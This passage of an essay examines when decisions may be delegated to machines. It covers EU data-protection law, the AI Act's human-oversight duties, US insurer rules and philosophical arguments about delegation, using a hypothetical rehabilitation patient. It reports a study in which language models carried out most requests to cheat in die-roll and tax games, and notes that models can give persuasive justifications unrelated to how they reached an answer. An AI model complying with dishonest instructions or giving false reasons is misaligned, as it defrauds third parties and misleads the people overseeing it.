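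The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a British company may now also automate decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests, if it tells people and offers them a human review.

### A credit score and a phone contract

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an argument that companies could use to try to avoid Article 22. A company would buy a score from another firm and have an employee sign the refusal. The scoring firm would then say that it had only supplied a number, and the company would say that a person had made the decision.

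After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe her an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so it applies whether or not the person objects.

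This requires courts to examine what the person who signed a decision relied on, which is the right way to detect nominal human control. But the court did not say how much reliance is too much. In SCHUFA's case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If a bank's staff departed from one score in five, the case would be much harder to judge.

In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025, the court said what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the credit firm must explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court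 or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

### The proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments seem to have shared some of this concern. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, says the text keeps the prohibition.

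The compromise still widens the contract exception. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would make "necessary" a much weaker requirement, since a bank employee can assess almost any loan. The applicant would keep her right to a human review afterwards, so the change would mostly affect whether a person or a machine makes the first decision.

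None of this was law by late October 2026. The governments had agreed on their negotiating position, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks would begin only once the European Parliament had agreed on its own.

### Oversight without a human decision

The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. A system's maker must design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

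The Act therefore requires that someone be able to intervene, but it rarely requires anyone to consider each case. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

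UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, went further. Its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 countries adopted, says that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The recommendation is not binding. The qualifier "as a rule" is necessary because a driverless taxi makes a life-and-death decision whenever it brakes for a child, and a government that applied the sentence without exceptions would have to ban a car that crashes much less often than human drivers do. It is also unclear whether the UK has ceded any decision in its liver scheme, where people wrote the formula but nobody chooses between the patients.

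### Doctors who must refuse in person

Several American states have passed narrower laws about health insurers. California's law, in force since January 2025, forbids software to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgment. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers to use automated systems to make these refusals, even in part.

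These laws restrict automated refusals but leave insurers free to automate approvals. That makes sense, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal may harm the patient's health. Insurers might respond by approving more care to save their doctors' time, which would help patients in the short run but probably raise premiums.

A doctor's involvement doesn't guarantee much, though. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payments in two months with the help of software that matched diagnoses to approved procedures. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. If the figures are right, these doctors spent less time on each decision than the Israeli officers who described approving targets in 20 seconds.

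### Marta's third week

Suppose Marta, who is 72, is recovering from a broken hip. Her doctor wants her to have three weeks of inpatient rehabilitation. Her private insurer's software predicts from her age, diagnosis and walking tests that two weeks will be enough, and the insurer refuses to pay for the third. She lives alone on the fourth floor of a building without a lift, but the software has no way to record this.

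| How the insurer decided | In an EU country | In California |
|---|---|---|
| The software refused by itself | Unlawful unless she explicitly consented or a special law allows it, because the decision uses health data | Unlawful |
| A doctor approved the refusal in five seconds | Probably still an automated decision | Unlawful, but hard to prove from a file with a doctor's name on it |
| A doctor read the file and agreed | Lawful under Article 22 if the doctor really weighed the case | Lawful if the doctor is competent in rehabilitation |
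| The software approved the third week by itself | Arguably under the same rule, though she has no reason to complain | Lawful |

In the EU, the insurer must have a doctor consider Marta's case unless she has consented to let the software decide or a law allows it. If the decision was automated, the insurer must also explain how her data led to "two weeks", for instance by telling her that a slower walking test would have given her three weeks. If she did consent, she can demand that a person reconsider, and she should tell that person about the stairs. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a separate firm that sold the insurer the prediction may also have legal duties to her if the insurer relies heavily on the prediction.

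The AI Act may not help her even after December 2027. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, as well as decisions about public healthcare benefits, but refusing a claim under a private policy isn't clearly either.

In California, the insurer's clinician must consider Marta's circumstances and her doctor's request, and the state may inspect the software. But if her insurance came from an employer that pays its workers' claims itself, federal law would largely exempt the plan from the state's rule. Most Americans with insurance through work are in such plans.

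### A well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that nobody has given a good general reason for such a right, though a human decision looks obviously desirable in Marta's case. He first points out that people are involved in every automated decision, since they choose the data and design the system. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgement at a particular time, after the machine has classified the person.

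He thinks accuracy doesn't justify the right, because machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective program for finding dangerous water pipes after residents objected, and the people who took over had a far lower success rate. He also finds no strong legal tradition of valuing participation in a decision for its own sake, since even defendants in criminal trials mostly have lawyers speak for them.

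Another possible reason is that a machine judges people by statistics about others. Huq discusses a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably believe that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past and sees it has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it weren't blue. Marta's insurer is in the owner's position, because its prediction would be the same whether she lived on the fourth floor or the ground floor. Huq replies that human decision-makers also rely on generalisations, and that if statistics make decisions more accurate, it is unclear why an individual should object to them.

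Huq suggests that people might instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system must not rely on flawed training data, must perform as well as industry standards require, and must respect privacy, equality and due process. This is broader than calibration in statistics, where a forecast is calibrated if its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the idea as a right to better decisions, by people or machines.

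Huq also doubts that individual appeals are the best way to correct mistakes, and warns in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* that they could even increase errors. In an invented example, an insurer's software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and 200 people appeal. The human reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see, but also 20% of the right ones. The appeals would then add more errors than they correct if fewer than 40 of the 200 concerned wrong refusals.

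| Wrongly refused people among the 200 who appeal | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Total mistakes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 28 | 80 |
| 20 | 16 | 36 | 120 |

With these reviewers, appeals reduce mistakes only if more than one in five of the people who appeal were wrongly refused. The situation in the second row could arise if confident, well-off people appeal regardless of merit while ill people give up. But a week of unnecessary rehabilitation counts the same in this example as sending Marta home too early. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, appeals do more good than harm in both rows.

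Huq's proposal is convincing for decisions like Flint's, where someone can dig up a pipe and see what it is made of. It covers less than it first appears to, because he accepts that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical element, or to cases where nobody can define what to predict. How much rehabilitation an insurer should pay for is partly an ethical question, and so is the choice of a five-year limit in the liver formula. A right to a well-calibrated machine also requires someone to check the calibration, which Marta can't do herself.

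### What a hearing adds

A hearing lets the person affected supply facts that the system lacks. Huq repeats a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. At a hearing, Marta could likewise mention her stairs. This is a good reason to let people respond, but a chatbot could also ask about stairs, and might do so more patiently than an overworked clerk.

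People also seem to value being heard when it changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. These students still thought the procedure was fairer than students with no say did, though less fair than those who could comment beforehand. The result may mean that being heard has value in itself, or that a sham hearing will pacify people. A human reviewer who never changes anything could make Marta feel better about a bad decision. Some people would also rather not face a human. Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that people claiming welfare might feel the same.

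The Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires an explanation, which is different from a reason. An explanation such as "A slower walking test would have given you three weeks" describes how the software behaves, whereas a reason such as "Two weeks is enough because most patients can manage at home by then" is something Marta can dispute. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) notes that American agencies must give the true reasons for their actions and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. An insurer that had a language model write a persuasive letter about another program's refusal would fail that test, as would a doctor who clicked first and composed her reasons later. Requiring genuine reasons is good, but the requirement applies to whoever decides and doesn't by itself mean that a person must decide.

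Law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make an argument that does require a human judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a man of theft decides knowing that she could one day be on trial herself, which a machine never could be. Greater accuracy doesn't answer this argument, which is about whether the judge is an equal of the person judged.

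The argument for judgment by one's peers is most persuasive for criminal punishment, where a community condemns one of its members. It is weaker for a loan or an insurance claim, since few people think of a bank clerk as a peer passing judgment on them. Judges and insurance doctors are also often richer than the people they decide about and may never be in their position. Still, the doctor who reads Marta's file will probably grow old, and may know what it is like to climb four flights of stairs with a bad hip. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. But they also warn that people often do badly at reviewing an algorithm's output.

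### Whether people can do the checking

That warning is a problem for nearly all of these laws. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the software, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that all of them assumed people could spot an algorithm's mistakes, while the research suggested that they mostly can't. He thinks such policies may do harm as well, because they make a faulty system look safe and leave a low-ranking employee to take the blame for its mistakes.

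The evidence from hospitals and courts mostly supports him. Doctors with a language model usually did no better than the model alone, and 90% of judges in one large city did worse than the bail score they were overruling. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* criticizes Article 22 for coming with no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. Regulators have said the reviewer needs authority and competence, so the criticism is a little unfair, but they have not said how many mistakes a competent reviewer should catch.

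One reply is that people check badly because of how organisations set up the task. The other 10% of judges outperformed the score by using information it lacked, and doctors did better with a system that showed them where they disagreed with the model. An insurer could give its doctors 20 minutes per refusal and have them write down their own view before they see the software's output. This might well help, but Green argues that somebody should show that it does before a government relies on it.

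Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that legislators want a person involved for many reasons besides catching errors. That person may be there to take responsibility, to treat people with dignity or to slow things down. A doctor who can refuse only 30 claims a day limits how many an insurer refuses, even if her judgement is no better than the software's. They think legislators should specify which of these jobs the person is there to do, because someone hired to be kind to patients may be bad at finding errors in a model.

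A third reply is that the person affected is a better checker than any official, since she knows her own circumstances and has a strong reason to look for a mistake. This favours the right to contest a decision over routine supervision. But few people use that right. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that patients with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023.

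Green would require public bodies to show, before they adopt a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works, and then to submit the case to democratic review. Airports already test their staff in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they inspect. An insurer could mix 100 refusals it knows are wrong into its doctors' ordinary work and count how many they reverse. Marta's right to a human decision would be worth having if they reversed 90, but if they reversed only five, she would be better off with Huq's well-calibrated machine. Neither Article 22 nor California's law requires insurers to run such a test.

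## The general arguments that some decisions may not be delegated

Testing Marta's reviewers would show whether they catch mistakes. Some philosophers think such a test would not settle whether a machine may decide, because certain decisions belong to people even when a machine would make fewer mistakes. They intend their arguments to apply to any kind of decision, so each argument should hold for the hospitals, courts and armies described so far.

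### Weizenbaum's outsider

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how seriously people took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that nobody should give computers the work of judges or psychiatrists. He granted that they might sometimes decide correctly, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His argument, as Moor presents it, is roughly this:

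1. A computer is an outsider to human life, as a traveller may be to a foreign culture.
2. An outsider decides on grounds that do not suit the situation.
3. People should not accept a decision made on such grounds, even a correct one.

Moor rejected premise 2 because it confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign physician may treat people in a remote tribe better than anyone in the tribe can, and a computer that will never have an infection may know how to treat one. He also pointed out that Weizenbaum's "bases" could mean the machine's inner workings or the reasons it gives. A computer might one day offer precedents or a theory of justice that experts found as good as their own.

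The results from the Boston emergency patients support Moor, because the language model named the right diagnosis more often than two physicians did, even though it had never felt chest pain. The sentencing of young offenders in Virginia is a better example for Weizenbaum, because youth is a poor reason for a longer sentence even when it helps to predict reoffending. But it would be an equally poor reason if a human judge relied on it, so the objection is to basing longer sentences on youth, not to using a computer.

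Moor's point about reasons is less convincing today. MYCIN could list the rules it had applied, but a language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this happens often. It matters most when the standard is fuzzy, because people must then rely on the reasons given. For now, the problem is a good argument against letting software alone certify that someone has the mental capacity to choose death. But better engineering might remove it, so this argument does not establish the permanent objection that Weizenbaum intended.

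### Moor's three maxims

Moor then considered and rejected three general rules, one of which was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He saw some sense in this rule, because a computer that decided which shoe a man put on first would make his life worse, however competently it chose. But if a computer made certain medical decisions far better than people, he thought the lives saved would outweigh anyone's wish to keep making them. That wish should count for less when a surgeon wants to choose which patient gets a liver, which is power over other people's lives, than when a woman wants to choose her own husband and takes most of the risk herself.

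Another rule was that computers should never make decisions that people make better. Moor's counterexamples were factory work and long space flights, which may be so boring or dangerous that sparing people the work justifies slightly worse decisions. Renewing prescriptions in Utah could be a similar case if it frees doctors to see sicker patients. But an Israeli officer also defended approving Lavender's targets quickly because it saved time. Patients in Utah get a cheap, quick renewal for accepting a small risk, while the families in the bombed houses got nothing for the time the officers saved. Moor's exception therefore needs a limit on whom the worse decisions may hurt.

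The last rule was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor answered with the example of a driverless car whose passengers cause accidents when they take the wheel. The bail courts provide some evidence for his view, since most judges in one large city did worse by overruling the score. VioGén's designers compromised by letting Spanish officers raise a woman's rating if they think it is too low, and an officer who raises it by mistake mostly wastes police time.

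According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, John Ladd, another early writer on computer ethics, agreed with Moor that neither people nor computers are always the better choice. But he held that people must be able to take back control wherever an error could be disastrous. By that standard, a driverless car would need an override even if letting passengers take over led to more accidents. The evidence may support Ladd's view for decisions in war but Moor's for driving.

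Moor did accept one prohibition, that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values or which of them come first. People judge every other decision by these goals and values, so if a computer changed them, people would have nothing more basic by which to judge the change. He gave the example of a computer that decided to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. He thought the prohibition would still let computers make a very wide range of decisions, because people seldom change their basic values.

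### Whether anyone can keep the values separate

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) replies that people cannot reserve the choice of values for themselves in this way, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make.

The medical cases support her. Everyone involved in the liver scheme values human life, but the formula's five-year limit helps decide whose life takes priority. No hospital had specified how the language models in Basu's experiment should weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, but each model had to weigh them somehow to give any advice. Moor's prohibition covers setting priorities among values, so it forbids much more than he supposed.

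He could reply that people chose the five-year limit and the computer only applies it. That is a fair defence of the liver formula, but it doesn't work for the language models, whose priorities researchers had to discover by experiment. A weaker version of his rule might survive Johnson's objection. It would allow a computer to apply priorities among values as long as people can find out what those priorities are and change them.

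### Kuflik on deferring and abdicating

In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik argued that people can reasonably defer to an expert, human or computer, but cannot reasonably give up what he called "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check from time to time that the expert is still doing the job they gave it, and be ready to take the job away.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuflik distinguished this periodic review from the power to override single decisions, and used patients' experience with doctors as a guide to balancing the two. The distinction keeps the sensible part of the rule about overrides. A self-driving car may have no brake pedal for its passenger, provided that somebody can take the whole fleet off the road. A court could likewise stop judges from overruling individual bail scores and still stop using the score the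 next year if it performed badly.

The liver scheme did poorly by this standard. Surgeons could decline any liver offered for a patient, but the health service was slow to correct the formula. Spain's interior ministry has revised VioGén repeatedly, though it still lacks the comparison that would show whether the ratings save lives.

Review also requires people who know enough to carry it out. Kuflik warned that if people rely on programs so much that they lose touch with the experience behind those programs, they magnify their own fallibility. Something like this may have happened to the Polish endoscopists. A hospital might need to keep some doctors practising without AI so that somebody can still judge the AI.

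Kuflik separately argued that people should do some tasks themselves, such as choosing a gift for a friend or solving the daily crossword, however reliably someone else could do them. Having an expert finish the crossword defeats its purpose. Choosing a spouse is partly like this, particularly if Chang is right that the choice involves a commitment nobody else can make. Bail is different because the defendant gains nothing when the judge assesses his risk without help. The argument therefore applies mainly to decisions about one's own life, and is little reason for judges and officials to keep theirs.

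### Whether anyone is left to blame

Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons has a general version, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn from experience.

1. When a decision does serious harm, somebody should answer for it.
2. Only a being that grasps moral reasons can answer for a decision.
3. Computers do not grasp moral reasons.
4. The people who build or use a learning machine cannot predict or control what it decides, so it is unfair to blame them.

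If all four are true, some harmful decisions by machines leave nobody to blame.

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) defends premises 2 and 3 but would still let computers make "derivative" decisions, which apply a rule that a person has made. In one example, a nurse follows a hospital's guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, where she has a heart attack. If the guidelines were bad, the people who wrote them are to blame, not the nurse. The same should be true if a computer had applied them.

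Premise 4 fails in several of the cases outside war. NHS Blood and Transplant can answer for the untested change that altered its liver rankings for eight days. The Dutch regulator could identify whom to fine when Uber's software suspended drivers. The premise is more plausible for a language model that recommends the wrong treatment for reasons nobody can identify, but a hospital that relied on the model without testing it would be at fault for doing so.

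Blame is also only one kind of responsibility that can be missing when a machine decides. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report that distinguishes between blame, a public account of what happened, and compensation for the victim. An insurance fund can pay an injured patient when nobody is to blame, but it can't explain to her why the machine made its choice.

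Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility for tragic choices, in which every option fails someone. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has wronged the other. Danaher explains this feeling with an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than between beliefs. A man who learns that his wedding was on a Saturday stops believing that it was on a Friday. But if he wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York, choosing Aruba doesn't stop him wanting New York. Moral conflicts leave a similar regret, because the claim that went unmet was still a real one.

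People often cope with such choices by passing them on, but this only moves the distress to somebody else. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who spare users from traumatic material by looking at it themselves. As far as anyone knows, machines feel no distress, so letting one choose could spare everyone that distress, as long as people do not then look for a human to blame.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. The farmers may be right to ask him, but that does not make them responsible for where he draws the line. Danaher adds that if every way of dividing the budget would have failed some patients, blaming the managers would have been unfair even if they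 had made the choice themselves.

This argument is persuasive for a surgeon in the liver scheme, who no longer has to feel that she passed over one of her own patients for another. It is less persuasive for the scheme's designers, who chose the five-year limit without time pressure and whom younger patients are entitled to ask why. Danaher also suggests that people might sometimes prefer a system that hides how it weighs competing claims. If the liver formula had worked that way, researchers would have had much more difficulty discovering how it treated younger patients.

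Relieving people of guilt could do great harm in war, because an army can choose how many people to attack and reluctance helps keep that number down. Relieving a surgeon of guilt over who receives a liver causes no extra deaths, since the liver will go to somebody however she feels. The officer who said that Lavender "did it coldly" was describing the relief that Danaher hopes for.

### Cheating through a machine

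A related worry is that people will use machines to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which people saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it. The last column of the table gives the share who would have been honest if they had picked at random, calculated from the number of options.

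| How the person took part | Honest | Honest if choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% | About 0% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if 2, report 2" | About 75% | About 0% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% | 33% |
| Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | 14% |

People cheated most when they could do so without giving explicit instructions to cheat. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. But only one end of the dial counted as honest, so careless or confused people would have looked dishonest too. The written rules are clearer evidence of cheating, because a rule like "if 2, report 6" is hard to write by accident.

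The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human helper and a language model. In the die game, people did not clearly ask the machine to cheat more often. In a second game, they declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, and they wanted human helpers to declare 85% of the earnings and machines 83%. The helpers' behavior differed much more than the instructions did. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though obeying would have earned them more. The models carried out about 60% of these requests in the tax game and 95% in the die game. An explicit ban at the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance more than any other warning. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

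Marta's insurer could benefit from both effects. A manager who would never tell a doctor to refuse care to a woman on the fourth floor might happily set a program's target for spending on rehabilitation. If he did give the order to a doctor, the doctor might refuse. That safeguard is not very reliable, however, since the human officers who approved Lavender's targets mostly went along.

Delegating can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The paper also cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who delegated to other people chose those who would give least to others. So how people delegate, and what they stand to gain, may matter as much as whether a machine is involved. The dial suggests that institutions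 should require whoever sets a system's objective to write down what the system should do in awkward cases.

### Acting rightly without understanding why

Someone who honestly wants to do the right thing may also hand the question to a machine. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means accepting another's word about what is right without grasping the reasons. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so. Eleanor may be right, but she can't explain why or work out what follows for a new case, such as wearing leather. Hills' objection is roughly this:

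1. To act well, a person must do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. A person who merely takes someone's word for it does not grasp those reasons.

So a person who defers does not act well, even when she does the right thing.

This shows at most that deference is second best. David Enoch replied in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that someone who refuses to defer to a person with better judgment is more likely to wrong somebody. She would be putting her own moral achievement ahead of the people her decision affects. This seems right in a bail court. A harmless defendant would rather go home because the judge followed a score she didn't understand than stay in jail because the judge thought hard and got it wrong.

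Deference fails when an act is supposed to express understanding, as an apology is. Suppose a woman apologises to her mother only because a chatbot told her to. The words may be perfect, but her mother wanted her to understand what she had done, and she doesn't. Few hospital or court decisions are like this, but many family decisions are.

Even where deference is acceptable, a person still has to find the better judge. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says he deliberately relies on other people for moral questions about his diet, the environment and politics, because he lacks the time to think them all through. He picks people with roughly his own outlook and occasionally does "spot tests" of their reasoning. This is sensible, although checking whether he agrees with their reasoning only partly tests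 whether they are right.

He is warier of machines, because their rare mistakes can be far stranger than a person's. He mentions two pricing programs that bid the price of a book about flies up to $23 million. Suppose a sensible friend is wrong in one decision out of ten and a machine in one out of 10,000. The machine does more harm overall only if its average mistake is more than 1,000 times as bad as the friend's. Its mistakes could be that bad when it judges whether missiles are on their way, but not when it recommends lunch.

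Deferring too often may also weaken people's ability to run the spot tests. Danaher, who defends delegation, concedes that people's moral "muscles" may atrophy if they seldom use them. This is a reason for people to keep making some moral decisions themselves, including ones that a machine would make slightly better.

### What people accept

In 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice reduced the aversion but did not remove it.

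More recent work suggests that people object less when a machine only enforces a rule. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found across five studies that people rated AI above humans for upholding moral rules that someone else had already set, because they assumed that it had no ulterior motives. That assumption is risky because software can serve the motives of the company that configured it, such as a wish to save money on insurance claims.

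Keswani and colleagues tried to set accuracy aside by asking 150 Americans to choose among three imaginary AIs that were equally accurate. One reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would, another explained itself truthfully but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the third could not explain itself. A clear majority preferred the one that reasoned like a person in five of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were much less likely to care which AI predicted the weather or scheduled meetings.

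Many people therefore share some of Weizenbaum's concern about the grounds of a decision, even when they expect no loss of accuracy. But the survey was small, and it gave only one of the three AIs the flattering description "thoughtful, informed". It also asked mainly which AI people would prefer, rather than whether an AI should decide at all.

Public acceptance matters in a democracy because a government needs a good reason to impose a system that most people reject. But acceptance doesn't show that a decision is right. People can reject a good system, as residents of Flint did with the pipe program, or welcome a bad one, as chatbot users did when they put more trust in the model that flattered them. A majority may also accept a rule that mainly harms other people. Even if most British adults accepted the liver formula, a 30-year-old on the waiting list could be right that it treats her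 unfairly. Surveys have asked Americans what kind of AI they would prefer for military targeting, but not the people it might select as targets, who are mostly in other countries.
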